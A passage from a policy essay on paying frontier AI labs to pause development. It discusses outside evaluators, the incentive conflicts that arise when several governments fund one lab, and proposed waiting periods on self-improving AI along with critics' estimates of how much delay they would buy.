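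A contract can deal with the last problem by requiring and paying for the tests. Early hold points would reduce the risk of stopping too late. The lack of an agreed standard is much harder to fix, and it affects every arrangement that depends on an evaluator, including the warning bonus. A fixed waiting period has an advantage here because it applies without anyone having to prove anything.

Several proposals could supply the evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and the company has since begun working with some. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the US Congress from the Office of Representative Trahan, provides for licensed "independent verification organizations". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President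 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. A customer could give any of these evaluators binding authority over its own project by writing it into the contract. The customer should also pay the evaluators itself, at a rate that doesn't depend on their verdict.

### When several governments pay

A joint project could undo these incentives if its member governments reward different things. Economists call this problem common agency, where several principals (the governments) try to influence one agent (the lab).

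Suppose one government offers a $50 million bonus for delivery by year's end, and another offers $40 million for a confirmed warning. A lab has found a possible danger and estimates a 50 percent chance that the evaluator will confirm it. Pausing to report it would earn the lab $20 million on average but forfeit the $50 million bonus, so the lab keeps working.

The second government could raise its bonus to $120 million, and the first might respond by raising its own to $55 million. The two governments would then be offering $175 million between them, but the lab would gain an average of only $5 million by pausing because their incentives would mostly cancel out.

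Governments may also spend too little because each hopes that another will pay. If an evaluation costs $20 million and is worth $8 million to each of four governments, it is worth $32 million to them together, but none would buy it alone. This problem is especially likely with standby costs, because if the government that asked for a pause had to pay for it, each member would wait for another to ask.

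The members could avoid most of these problems by signing a single contract with one fee, one set of thresholds and fixed shares of every cost, including the cost of pauses. They would also have to ban separate bonuses and disclose any other business they did with the lab. Otherwise, a member could promise the lab a large military order if the model arrived on time, which would give the lab a strong reason to rush even though the joint contract looked neutral.

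The same problem can arise within one government, as it did when the Department of Energy's weapons and safety offices disagreed over the contractor's score at Rocky Flats. Investors also act as principals, because they reward the lab for commercial growth, but governments can't bring them into the agreement.

### Waiting periods and rivals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a different sort of delay. It sets out five principles for US law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the waiting period substantially.

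This would cost much less than the pause in the example, because the lab could keep using its computers, continue testing the model and, if the rules allowed, sell it. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones. It has also delayed the main training run for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The rise suggests that investors didn't expect these steps to cost the company much, though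 one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Critics also doubt that the steps will achieve much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, the waits would total only 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tries to estimate the effects. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues, would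 put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These forecasts are uncertain, but if the lab's researchers kept finding better methods during a pause, the customer could spend $600 million on an idle training run and gain very little time. The contract should therefore list the activities that must stop, including both the training run and the use of the new model for capabilities research.

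Amodei's five principles would put duties on companies and give powers to governments, but they do not include paying labs to wait. The stop-work clause comes closer to a paid pause because it already compensates contractors for time lost to a halt, though only when the customer orders the halt.

Payment alone also can't protect a paused lab from rivals that keep going. The customer could offer the same terms to several labs. Pausing four labs for three months at $200 million a month each would cost $2.4 billion, which a group of governments could afford. But a lab that expected to overtake the others could refuse. Labs that tried to coordinate a slowdown on their own could face legal trouble, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois have still asked the leading labs to set up a joint pacing framework.

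Foreign rivals are harder to bind by contract. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. If so, an American lab that paused would lose less of its lead over Chinese companies than it feared. But that would help little if the lab's closest rival was another American company outside the contract.
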